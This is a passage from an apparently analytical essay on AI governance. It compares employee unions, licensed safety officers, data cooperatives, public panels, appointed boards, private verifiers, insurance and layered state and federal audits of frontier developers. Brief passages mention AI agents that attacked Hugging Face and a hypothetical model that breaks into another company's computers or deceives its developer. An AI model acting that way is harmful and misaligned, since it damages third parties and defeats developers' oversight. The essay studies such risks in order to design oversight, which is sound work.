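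This is a clever answer to the race between rivals, but it has legal limits. The protection against dismissal covers strikes over working conditions, so staff who struck over a purely public danger could lose their jobs. American labour law also excludes most managers, including many of the senior people whose names gave the July letter its weight. Courts are most willing to exempt unions from competition law when unions bargain over pay and conditions, and might not extend that exemption to a deal about which models companies may build.

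Automation could weaken the threat to strike as well. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. If AI takes over more of the research, a walkout will hurt a developer less, so employees could lose their leverage just as the danger they warned about in July arrives. An agreement giving staff lasting rights would be more useful if they won it early.

The nearest thing to a member-run body of AI workers is forming at Google DeepMind in London. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. Bot Mutiny's article says about 1,000 staff would qualify, while Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number at 1,200 and expects a vote soon. Google DeepMind says it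 has acted in good faith throughout.

The organisers want staff to have the right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds. Much of the motivation came from the Israeli military's use of the company's technology in Gaza, and military work remains a central concern. Their aim is legitimate, but it differs from preventing an accident with a frontier model. A right to refuse also protects the person who objects without stopping the project, because a manager can give the work to someone else. It would restrain the company only if enough people with the necessary skills refused together.

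Others have organised across companies. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned publicly in September and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that workers at several developers then met in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and that some urged their executives to pause. One new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, supports employees who want to organise but has no known power to compel developers to act.

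### When staff own part of the company

Many AI employees receive shares as part of their pay, so a decision that delays a model can cost them money. If a six-month delay cut a company's value by 10%, a researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000. The pressure to oppose a delay may be strongest before a company first sells shares to the public, which both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to do within a year, according to The Irish Times.

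Shares can also give an employer a hold over people who leave. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the shares of departing staff who refused to promise never to criticise it. The company dropped the terms after they became public, and said it had never used them. The 2023 crisis over Altman also threatened a planned sale that would have let OpenAI staff turn shares into cash. Nobody can tell how far this influenced the employees who demanded his return, but members of an oversight body should not have financial interests that raise such doubts about their motives.

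Wealth can also make employees more independent, since a researcher who has already sold some shares can afford to resign. A staff body could encourage that independence by barring its officers from owning shares in their employer. It might let them exchange those shares for a fund that holds equal stakes in every developer. Their holdings would then give them no reason to favour one company over another, but they would still profit if the whole industry grew faster. Only a fund with no AI companies would remove that interest, and few employees may want to make the exchange while share prices are rising.

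### Could a licence make safety staff more independent?

Thomas proposes that developers appoint licensed safety officers, and he wants these employees to have a professional affiliation outside the company. The officers would have a joint committee modelled on one in the American electricity industry. He compares their licence to the recognition that actuaries and lawyers get from their professions.

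A licence matters most when the law forbids certain work without it. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. Missouri's licensing board later revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design. Engineers who approve a dangerous structure can therefore lose their careers as well as their jobs, which gives them a reason to resist a client who wants to rush the work. If a developer could not release a model without a licensed officer's signature, the officer could block the release by refusing to sign.

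Most American states exempt engineers who work on their own company's products from licensing, so the rules are weakest for the engineers who most resemble AI researchers. Licensing boards also usually act after the harm, as Missouri's did. Withdrawing an officer's licence after a catastrophe would punish the right person but help nobody else, so the board would also need to discipline officers for careless approvals that caused no damage.

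The number of signatures required would matter as much as the licence. Suppose a developer has five officers, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If the company needs only one signature and may ask all five, the chance that the model is approved is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If it needs three signatures, the chance falls to about 6%. These figures assume that the officers judge independently, but colleagues with the same information and the same shares would tend to make the same mistakes. Requiring every refusal to be reported to the committee would help, because a manager could not then quietly try the next officer.

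Under Thomas's plan, the officers would not run their own organisation. They could if they elected the committee and the committee, rather than the self-regulatory body, decided who kept a licence. That would make the officers more independent of the companies, but it would create another group that might protect its own members. Professional bodies have often done this, which is one reason to include outsiders on the panels that judge complaints.

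### Why customers have little power

Users far outnumber employees, and a faulty model would directly harm some of them. But they see only what a released product does. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so no customer could have noticed a problem with it beforehand.

Customers can withhold their money, but a developer would barely notice unless very many of them did. If a million subscribers each paying $20 a month cancelled together, a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion would lose $240 million a year, or 0.6% of its revenue. Many of those subscribers would probably move to a rival taking similar risks. Large business customers have more bargaining power, but they are likely to use it first on prices and reliability.

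Customers also have different interests from the public. Someone who relies on a model at work benefits from a quick release and bears only a tiny part of the risk that the model helps a stranger make a weapon. A users' association might therefore press for lower prices and fewer refusals before pressing for a slower release.

### What a cooperative could withhold

A cooperative is a business that its members own and control, usually with one vote each. In a data cooperative, members pool their personal data and decide together who may use it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares this to a credit union, where members do the same with their savings. In a data trust, people instead hand control of their data to a trustee who has a legal duty to act in their interest.

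People have more leverage over a developer when they pool their data. A developer that wants medical records can easily do without one patient's, but if a cooperative controls the records of 10 million patients, the developer has to negotiate with it or do without them all. The cooperative could demand an independent safety test, or the right to inspect how the company uses the data. Unlike a group of customers, who can only stop buying a finished product, the cooperative controls something the company needs to make one.

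The cooperative's power is limited because a developer can often find other data and has already copied much of the public internet. Once the developer has trained a model on the cooperative's data, the cooperative cannot easily take that data back, so it has the most bargaining power before it hands anything over. It could release data in stages, or use federated learning, in which each member trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Federated learning would keep the data under the members' control, and they could stop taking part if the developer broke its promises.

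Controlling computing power would give a cooperative more lasting leverage over a developer, because the developer needs it both to train a model and to run it. Computing power is also easy to measure and cut off. But the largest developers own their data centres or rent them from other large companies, and a cooperative would have to raise billions of dollars to replace even part of that supply. Existing public computing schemes would not give users this leverage either, because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, administrators rather than users decide who may use the American and European ones.

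A cooperative's members join partly to share the income from their data, so they could accept a higher price in place of a stricter safety test. Non-members would have no vote on that choice, even if the resulting model put them at risk. The cooperative's rules would need to prohibit trading some safety conditions for money.

### Ostrom's principles applied to shared AI

Garrido-Merchán maps these arrangements more broadly. He divides the resources behind AI into data, computing power, models, energy, and the shared knowledge used to evaluate models, then asks how well existing institutions apply each of Ostrom's eight design principles to each resource. Data has the most developed institutions because trusts and cooperatives already have established legal forms.

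Graduated sanctions are the least developed of the eight. Most groups can expel a member who breaks the rules but have no milder penalty. If one hospital in a federated learning project sends corrupted results, for example, the others can only remove it. They may tolerate a minor breach because expulsion seems too harsh, and members then learn that minor breaches go unpunished. The irrigators and villagers whom Ostrom studied avoided this by starting with very small fines.

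A data cooperative could copy that approach with a developer. It might ask for an explanation after a late safety report, withhold the next batch of data after a second late report, and end the contract after a serious breach. These steps would work only while the developer wanted more data.

Garrido-Merchán fairly calls his assessment "a map, not a measurement". He judged each combination himself on a four-point scale, and for data trusts and cooperatives he cites more papers proposing them than records of how they performed. He also concludes that a commons lasts longer when it combines several resources, such as data and computing power. This is plausible, since a cooperative with data but no computing power depends on someone else to train a model. But unlike Ostrom, who could study villages that were centuries old, he did not follow a set of projects over time to see which survived.

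The map also covers groups that manage their own resources, which is a different task from overseeing a company. For example, volunteers in the BigScience project built BLOOM, a large language model, on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022 under a licence that restricted harmful uses. They governed their own model, but this gave them no say over other developers' models.

### Asking a sample of the public

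Anthropic came closest to letting the public write a model's rules in a 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, which it ran with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. A "constitution" here is a list of principles that Anthropic uses in training to steer a model's answers. The company had written its own and wanted to see what ordinary people would write.

A survey firm recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers also screened for some familiarity with AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per person.

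Polis sorted the participants into two groups by their opinions, and the organisers looked for statements that both groups supported. Participants broadly agreed on most statements. The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, but put more weight on balanced answers and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The two scored about equally on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability, and the two had similar political leanings. Public input therefore did not make the model less capable, though results from a small research model are weak evidence about the largest ones.

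The participants only advised. Anthropic and its partner wrote the opening statements, removed some contributions, merged similar ones and turned the results into principles. Anthropic had not promised to use the constitution in a product, and no participant could object if it didn't. The experiment did influence the Claude 3 models the following year, through a principle on disability rights that Anthropic chose to adopt.

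The participants also answered a fairly easy question. People need no special knowledge to say how a chatbot should treat them, but to judge whether a model is safe to release, they would need confidential test results and time with experts who disagreed. And a sample of Americans could not represent people in other countries, who might suffer equally from a disaster.

### Letting internet users vote

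In 2000 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses, let internet users elect five members of its 19-seat board, one for each region of the world. Anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could join for free.

About 158,000 people registered, far more than ICANN had expected. Around 76,000 of them completed the process, which required a code sent by post, and about 34,000 voted, or 45% of those eligible. But the world had roughly 360 million internet users at the time, so fewer than one in 10,000 voted.

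| Region | Votes cast |
|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 17,745 |
| Europe | 11,309 |
| North America | 3,449 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1,402 |
| Africa | 130 |

With so few voters, organised groups had a large advantage. Japanese companies encouraged their staff to register, and a Fujitsu executive easily won the Asian seat. In Germany the press urged readers to join, and the European seat went to a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. In Africa 66 people could have chosen the continent's director. None of this broke the rules, and the winners may have been good candidates, but the results reflected who had organised. A frontier developer with thousands of employees and millions of users could organise very effectively.

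The elections did bring in critics of ICANN. The North American winner, Karl Auerbach, asked to inspect the organisation's records, as a director is entitled to do. ICANN set conditions he would not accept, so he sued, and a Californian court ruled in his favour in 2002. An elected overseer may therefore need a clear legal right to information as well as a seat.

ICANN ended direct elections after that single round. Its president argued in 2002 that a global online vote could not produce a representative result, and a nominating committee took over choosing several of the directors. The low turnout made his argument reasonable, but the argument also suited ICANN, which had found its elected critics troublesome.

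Sampling avoids ICANN's main problem because organisers choose the participants at random or to match the population, so nobody can win by registering more supporters. The Anthropic experiment selected people this way but gave them no binding vote. A developer or a government could give a randomly chosen panel the final decision on a particular question, pay its members for their time, and provide independent advice and access to the evidence. Whoever chose the question and the experts would still have a great deal of influence.

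### An appointed board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Users can appeal to the Board, but they do not elect its members. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it select the others. Meta funds the Board through a trust it set up with $130 million in 2019. The company cannot take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the money will eventually run out, and Meta has a say in whether to add more.

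The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but its advice on wider policy does not bind the company. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), say in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 decisions and over 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in full or in part. This suggests the Board has some influence, but the figure counts a small change in wording the same as a major change in policy.

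Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to set up similar bodies, with funding the company cannot withdraw and members it can remove only for serious cause. The company would also have to respond publicly to every recommendation. They criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority of the company's board seats, because its governing agreement is secret and shareholders keep powers to override the Trust. Yoshino and Lemos have an obvious interest in promoting the Board's model, but these are sensible tests for any overseer that a company creates for itself.

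The Board's narrow power would suit some AI decisions better than others. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post a month later with limited harm, but it cannot recall an AI model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. An AI board would therefore have to rule before release. A company may also be much less willing to give up control over its main product than over single posts.

### How the groups compare

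| Group | Knowledge | Leverage | Representativeness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees acting together** | High, including unreleased models | High while researchers are scarce | Low, since most people at risk work elsewhere | Low, because the developer provides their pay and shares |
| **Licensed safety officers** | High | High if the law requires their signatures | Low, though a licence could include a duty to the public | Moderate if they can change employers and hold no shares |
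| **Customers** | Low, limited to released products | Low unless very many act together | Partial, because they also gain from quick releases | High |
| **Data or computing cooperative** | Low unless its contracts require disclosure | Potentially high while the developer needs its resource | Members only | High unless it depends on one developer's money |
| **Sample of the public, as in Collective Constitutional AI** | Low without expert help | None, because Anthropic kept the decision | High for American adults, but not for other countries | Low, because Anthropic helped to run the process |
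| **Directors elected by users, as at ICANN** | Moderate, though one had to sue for records | Five of 19 board votes | Low, because few people voted | High, but organised groups could win seats |
| **Appointed board, as at Meta** | Moderate, and mostly about single cases | Binding on particular posts only | Low, because users have no vote | Moderate, because a trust holds the money but Meta supplied it |

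## How could oversight be divided among several layers?

Employees see what happens inside a developer but depend on it for their pay, while the public is independent but sees very little. Layered oversight, like the nested groups of irrigators Ostrom studied, tries to combine insiders' knowledge with outsiders' independence. Each outer layer should supply something the inner ones lack, such as its own evidence, the power to stop a release, or authority over companies that refuse to join. A layer that adds nothing new still costs money, and it may do harm because people in the other layers may be less careful when they know it is there.

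### From the boardroom outwards

The innermost layer is a board committee or trust inside the company. It can ask for test results on unreleased models and question the staff who produced them. If the company's rules allow, it can also order management to hold a model back without proving that anyone broke the law. But it sees only its own company and depends on management for most of its information. Shareholders or staff may also force it to back down, as OpenAI's employees did to their board in 2023.

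An association of developers can compare failures across companies and, if three members have had the same one, warn the rest. Ball (2025) says in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that an intermediary would also let developers share safety research with less risk of breaking competition law. The association can order its members to do whatever they have agreed to accept, and they can overrule it by changing its rules. If the association is a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO), a government agency can also overrule it.

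Private verifiers add judgement that does not depend on the developers' votes. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private assessor that a government licenses to check developers against set safety outcomes. It may see confidential documents and test unreleased models. Normally it can only report a problem or refuse a certificate, and the licensing agency can revoke its licence.

A government agency adds the power to compel companies. It can fine a company that ignores a verifier, and several proposals would let it halt a release, subject to the courts. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes emergency orders that would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. A national agency can also draw on classified intelligence and weapons expertise. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology,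 who annotated OpenAI's federal plan provision by provision, warns that the necessary security clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form.

Agreements between countries extend oversight to developers that no single government can reach. However, the parties see only what governments choose to share, each government has to enforce the agreement at home, and any of them can withdraw. This outermost layer therefore covers the most developers but has the weakest powers, at least while the United States and China stay out of arrangements such as the Paris call.

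| Layer | What it sees | What it can order | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Board committee or trust** | One company's internal reports and unreleased models | A delay, if the company's rules allow | Often the full board or shareholders |
| **Association of developers** | Whatever members must share | Whatever members have accepted | Its members, and an agency if it is supervised |
| **Licensed verifier** | Confidential records and perhaps models | Usually nothing, though it can refuse a certificate | The agency that licensed it |
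| **State or national agency** | Company reports, audits and its own tests | Fines and, in some proposals, a halt | Courts and the legislature |
| **Agreement between countries** | What governments share | Only what each government will enforce | Any government, within its own borders |

### Two designs for private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, proposes a design she calls "regulatory markets". Governments would license private regulators and hold them responsible for safety, and developers would have to pay for their oversight, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

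Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The government has decided that no model may make a successful attack on the power grid significantly more likely, and it has licensed four private regulators to ensure this. The developer must hire one of them, and it picks the one that tests models on a simulated grid because the others demand months of paperwork. The model breaks into the simulated control room, so the regulator requires stronger safeguards before release.

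In this design, the government checks whether the models that each private regulator approves meet the required outcome, and it withdraws the licence of a regulator whose models keep falling short. It does not have to understand every test. Competition should then reward whoever finds the cheapest way to make models safe. But officials need a way to measure the outcome without waiting for attacks on the grid. If they rely on a standard test, private regulators may learn to prepare their clients for it.

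Ball would make oversight optional. A developer could decline to take part and face the ordinary risk of lawsuits, or it could take part and have a private body, authorised by the government, check that it met a heightened standard of care. Ball wrote his paper while a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned this idea into model legislation. He prefers to examine whole companies, including their research practices and the models only their staff use, because developers now update their models almost every week.

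In return, the developer would receive protection from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misuse its models. If a criminal used one of its models to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. The protection would not cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights law.

Developers have more reason to join Ball's scheme when they expect lawsuits to cost them more. If a developer expects to lose $50 million a year to claims over misuse, and meeting the private body's demands would cost $30 million, it will join. If it expects to lose only $5 million, because courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their customers do, it will stay out. The scheme therefore needs strict liability law to persuade developers to join, but it then removes part of that liability from those who do, which leaves the victims of misuse to bear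 much of the cost.

### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

In both designs, developers would usually select and pay the organisations that judge them, and AI Frontiers objects that this rewards leniency. A verifier with four clients, each paying $20 million a year, would lose a quarter of its income if it refused to approve one client's model and that client left, but it might never lose any money by approving a dangerous model. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so a verifier could not easily replace a lost client.

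Recent laws address the crudest conflict of interest, which is a fee that depends on the result. California's new act on verifiers forbids such fees but lets a company pay market rates, and Illinois has a similar rule for auditors. Under both rules, verifiers and auditors can still hope that a satisfied client will hire them again next year. An earlier version of California's act on AI auditors also banned them from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit.

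Supporters of private verification rely on licensing to keep verifiers rigorous. Fathom argues that competing verifiers will keep improving their methods, and that a government can revoke the licence of any whose work "does not hold up in the field". This threat could be powerful, since losing a licence would harm a verifier more than losing a client. But officials can carry it out only if they find out that a verifier has been lenient, which means examining some of the same models themselves.

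ARI says no healthy market of verifiers exists, so the government should begin by doing every examination. In a second phase, each developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each type of risk. In a third phase, the government would choose a verifier to take over most of its own share of the work. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, verifiers would rotate, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

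The paired examinations are the best part of this plan. If the verifiers that developers choose consistently approve what the verifiers the government chooses reject, the regulator has evidence of leniency before anything goes wrong. The government would also keep doing some examinations of each type itself, so that it could reproduce a verifier's work. The plan costs more than a single private audit, and it depends on the government hiring examiners, when its difficulty doing so is the problem private verification is supposed to overcome.

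### Liability insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. Unlike a verifier on a fixed fee, an insurer would have to pay if it accepted a careless developer and something went wrong.

An insurer has an incentive to reduce a developer's risk, but only for losses up to the policy limit. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its policy pays the first $1 billion. Inspections that halved the chance would prevent an average of $500 million of damage a year but save the insurer only $5 million. The insurer would not willingly spend more than that $5 million on inspections, enough to pay five engineers for a year at the $1 million Thomas uses as a benchmark.

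Insurers can also be lenient. Trout cites cases in which they underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. He therefore favours a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer covering the few major developers, and rejects a broad mandate that any policy would satisfy. The narrow mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a firm owns to insure itself. Without rivals, the specialised insurer would have less reason to offer easy terms, though it might charge too much or become complacent.

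Trout would prefer that insurer to be a mutual, as in the nuclear industry. It would then be a member-run body, and developers would have the same reason as nuclear plant owners to watch one another, at least for losses below the policy limit.

Insurance does not fit easily with Ball's design. If the law protected a developer from claims over its customers' misuse, the insurer would owe nothing for that misuse and would have no reason to prevent it. Insurance fits better with verification, since an insurer could hire the verifier instead of the developer doing so, and the insurer would want to hear about problems.

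### What the law requires so far

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that no developer has to use an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in the state. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help shape the criteria but won't have the final say.

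SB 813 was originally much closer to Ball's design. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described an early version as giving civil immunity for harm from models that a private body had certified. More precisely, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), that version presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and a victim could try to rebut that presumption. Legislators dropped the presumption, and under the final act a suitable audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Only the liability protection failed, although AI Frontiers reports that the bill itself did.

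*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessment. The bill creates a recognised class of assessors, but developers have lost the main reason Ball gave for submitting to assessment. Connecticut kept more of that incentive. AI Frontiers reports that the state may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot scheme, and that their certificates will help a company in court without fully protecting it.

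California's other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. By 1 January 2029 the state must open a public registry, and from that date nobody may carry out a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The state can remove auditors who break the rules, and the public can report misconduct.

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have no such requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety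 and Transparency Standards* (2026). These sums are small for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in the engrossed bill, which predates the signed act.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has an auditor check whether the developer follows the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The developer must follow its own framework, so the auditor can catch departures from it. But the developer chooses its own risk thresholds, so a weak framework could pass, as it could under the White House accord.

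The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fill that gap for the biggest companies. Large developers would hire an auditor each year to check compliance, meaning whether they follow their framework. A licensed IVO would also assess adequacy, meaning whether the framework is good enough, at "very large" developers. These are developers that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

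An adequate framework is one that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving the methods to verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. But judging adequacy means weighing new medicines or higher incomes against a chance of mass deaths, which takes more than technical skill. ARI would never let a private body make that judgement, because it is a matter of public policy. ARI is more convincing on this point, although a verifier could still supply the risk estimates that the government's decision depends on.

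| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Must developers hire a checker? | What the checker examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | Law, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No | The risks of an AI system, using the IVO's own methods |
| **California AB 1405** | Law, with compulsory registration of auditors from 1 January 2029 | No | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
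| **Illinois SB 315** | Law, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, if they are large | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Not passed | Yes, if they are large | Compliance, and adequacy at very large developers |

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July 2026 and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In late November Tam reported that none of the federal proposals for mandatory audits had become law. The FRONTIER Act, like the Banks–Schiff bill, will expire if Congress does not pass it before January.

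### When three checks share a blind spot

More layers should catch more breaches, but how many more depends on whether the layers make the same mistakes. Suppose a verifier, an association and an agency each miss 20% of a developer's breaches. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss the same breach is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that all three rely on data the developer gives them, and that 10% of breaches leave no trace in that data. Each layer still misses 20% overall. Out of 1,000 breaches, 100 are invisible to everyone, and each layer misses another 100 of the 900 visible ones, or one in nine. The chance that all three miss a breach is now

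0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or 10.1%.

Together, the layers miss more than 12 times as many breaches in one case as in the other. A reviewer could not detect this difference from any single layer's record, because each layer misses one breach in five in both cases.

Adding another layer that uses the same data barely helps, and neither would better analysis. Even if three layers analyzed the developer's data perfectly, they would miss the 10% of breaches that the data omits. But if one of three layers had its own source of evidence and missed 20% of breaches independently of the others, the three together would miss only about 2.2%.

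| Arrangement | Breaches that every layer misses, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three layers with independent errors | 8 |
| Three layers that all rely on the developer's data | 101 |
| Four layers that all rely on the developer's data | 100 |
| Three layers, one with its own evidence | 22 |

The percentages are invented, and real errors are never fully independent, because a breach that one expert struggles to notice is usually hard for others to notice too. Still, the calculation is a reason to ask where each layer gets its information before asking how many layers there are.

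By this standard, Illinois's audits are weaker than they first appear, because the developer can limit what the state learns from them. The engrossed bill gives the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. But the developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and the state receives the audit report with the developer's redactions. The bill exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, which suggests that officials might obtain some, but its audit provisions give them no clear right to one.

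Illinois's whistleblower rules offer a better source of separate evidence because reports don't have to go through management first. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting process for staff and send monthly updates to employees who report a problem. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, staff who work on safety risks may also use the attorney general's hotline. Under the engrossed bill, members of the public can report serious incidents too.

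Other layers could have their own sources of evidence. An agency could run its own tests on a model, and suppliers of computing power could report unusually large training runs. An embedded evaluator could look at raw records before anyone summarised them, though the records would still be on the developer's own systems. Lawsuits are another source, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. Ball's protection from lawsuits therefore has another drawback, since it would add a private check but remove one that has its own access to evidence.

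### Duplicated work, gaps and blame

A developer could soon face an audit under the White House accord, another in Illinois and perhaps two kinds of federal examination. Much of the paperwork would be the same. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, existing audits that meet its requirements. Under ARI's plan, complying with a federal rule would satisfy any equivalent or weaker state rule.

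Sharing work saves money, but it can reduce several layers of oversight to a single check. If a board committee, a state and a federal agency all accept the same audit, all three repeat its errors. A sensible compromise would be to share definitions, forms and factual records while letting each layer choose some of its own tests.

Gaps in oversight are more dangerous than duplication, and differing definitions create some of them. Illinois's engrossed bill counts the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, while the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might go unreported under the Illinois bill, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

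The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds leave another gap. A developer that had spent $30 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion in three years would not count as very large, so no IVO would have to judge whether its framework was adequate. Such a developer could still train a highly dangerous model. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if cheaper training brought dangerous abilities within reach of smaller companies.

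The FRONTIER Act could also leave a temporary gap in oversight. It would override some state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to BillTrack50. Khan warns of OpenAI's plan that if Congress overrides state rules before federal tests and assessors are ready, nobody will be doing the work in the meantime, and the same concern applies to the Act. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was operating.

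Even without gaps, layers can rely on each other too much. If three independent layers each become less careful because the other two are checking, and their miss rates rise from 20% to 40%, together they would miss 6.4% of breaches. Two careful layers would miss only 4%. The agency may assume that the verifier tested a model thoroughly while the verifier assumes that the agency will catch anything serious, and after an accident each can blame the other.

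The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the required safety. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This rule makes it clear whether the verifier or the developer was at fault. It may also encourage verifiers to report every conceivable weakness, although doing so would not protect a verifier that had failed to recommend an adequate remedy.

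A June draft of the bill would have protected the verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. ARI would allow limited protection while the government is examining the same risks, and withdraw it once the public depends mainly on the verifiers. That is a reasonable way to attract new firms without excusing negligence when the public is relying on them.

Giving every layer a veto would make responsibility clearer, but it would also block more safe models. If three layers each independently rejected 5% of safe models by mistake, together they would block about 14%. Developers would have good reason to resist such a system or look for ways around it. It would be better to let every layer raise an alarm and require one named official to respond by a deadline, with the power to halt the release in the meantime.

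## How could these bodies hold developers, and themselves, to account?

To hold a developer to account, an overseer must learn of a breach, judge it, make the developer answer for it, and check that the developer has fixed the problem. Since September 2026, developers have worked mostly on the first of these steps, by letting outsiders inspect them. The later steps have received much less thought. Thomas notes that the proposals for a supervised body broadly agree that models should meet standards before release, but do not describe who would check this or what would happen to a developer that broke or disputed a ruling.

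### Reports from companies and their staff

The easiest way to learn of a breach is for the developer to report it. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. OpenAI also wants to report incidents to the federal government and said in September that it would propose a way to do so, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint. But the developer must first notice the incident and decide that it meets the legal definition.

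Companies will report more problems if they expect reporting to harm them less than staying silent. American pilots send reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. An AI body could likewise separate the staff who receive reports from those who impose penalties. Anonymity would be harder to protect, though, because readers could often guess which of five or six developers had the incident.

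Employees can report risks that their company has not reported. California law protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to their managers, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It does not cover reports to a private oversight body, so the body would need its members to promise by contract not to retaliate against employees who report to it. Executives of the accused company might sit on the body's board, so reports should go to staff who answer only to the independent governors.

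Rewards could help too, as they did at Castellón, where the accuser kept a third of the fine. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. But AI penalties are small compared with AI pay. A 30% share of Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation would be $300,000, and a researcher with $5 million in company shares would lose more than that if the report cut the share price by 7%. Such a researcher would probably care more about being protected from dismissal, and from losing shares when they leave, than about a reward.

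### The promise of embedded evaluators

Audits can find problems that a developer has not admitted. Thomas wants the body's examiners to audit how a developer selects data, trains models and monitors them after release. The audits would also cover models that only the developer's staff use. However, an auditor who visits once a year mostly sees records of past decisions, while an evaluator embedded in the company all year can learn of a decision when there is still time to change it.

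In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei considered them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

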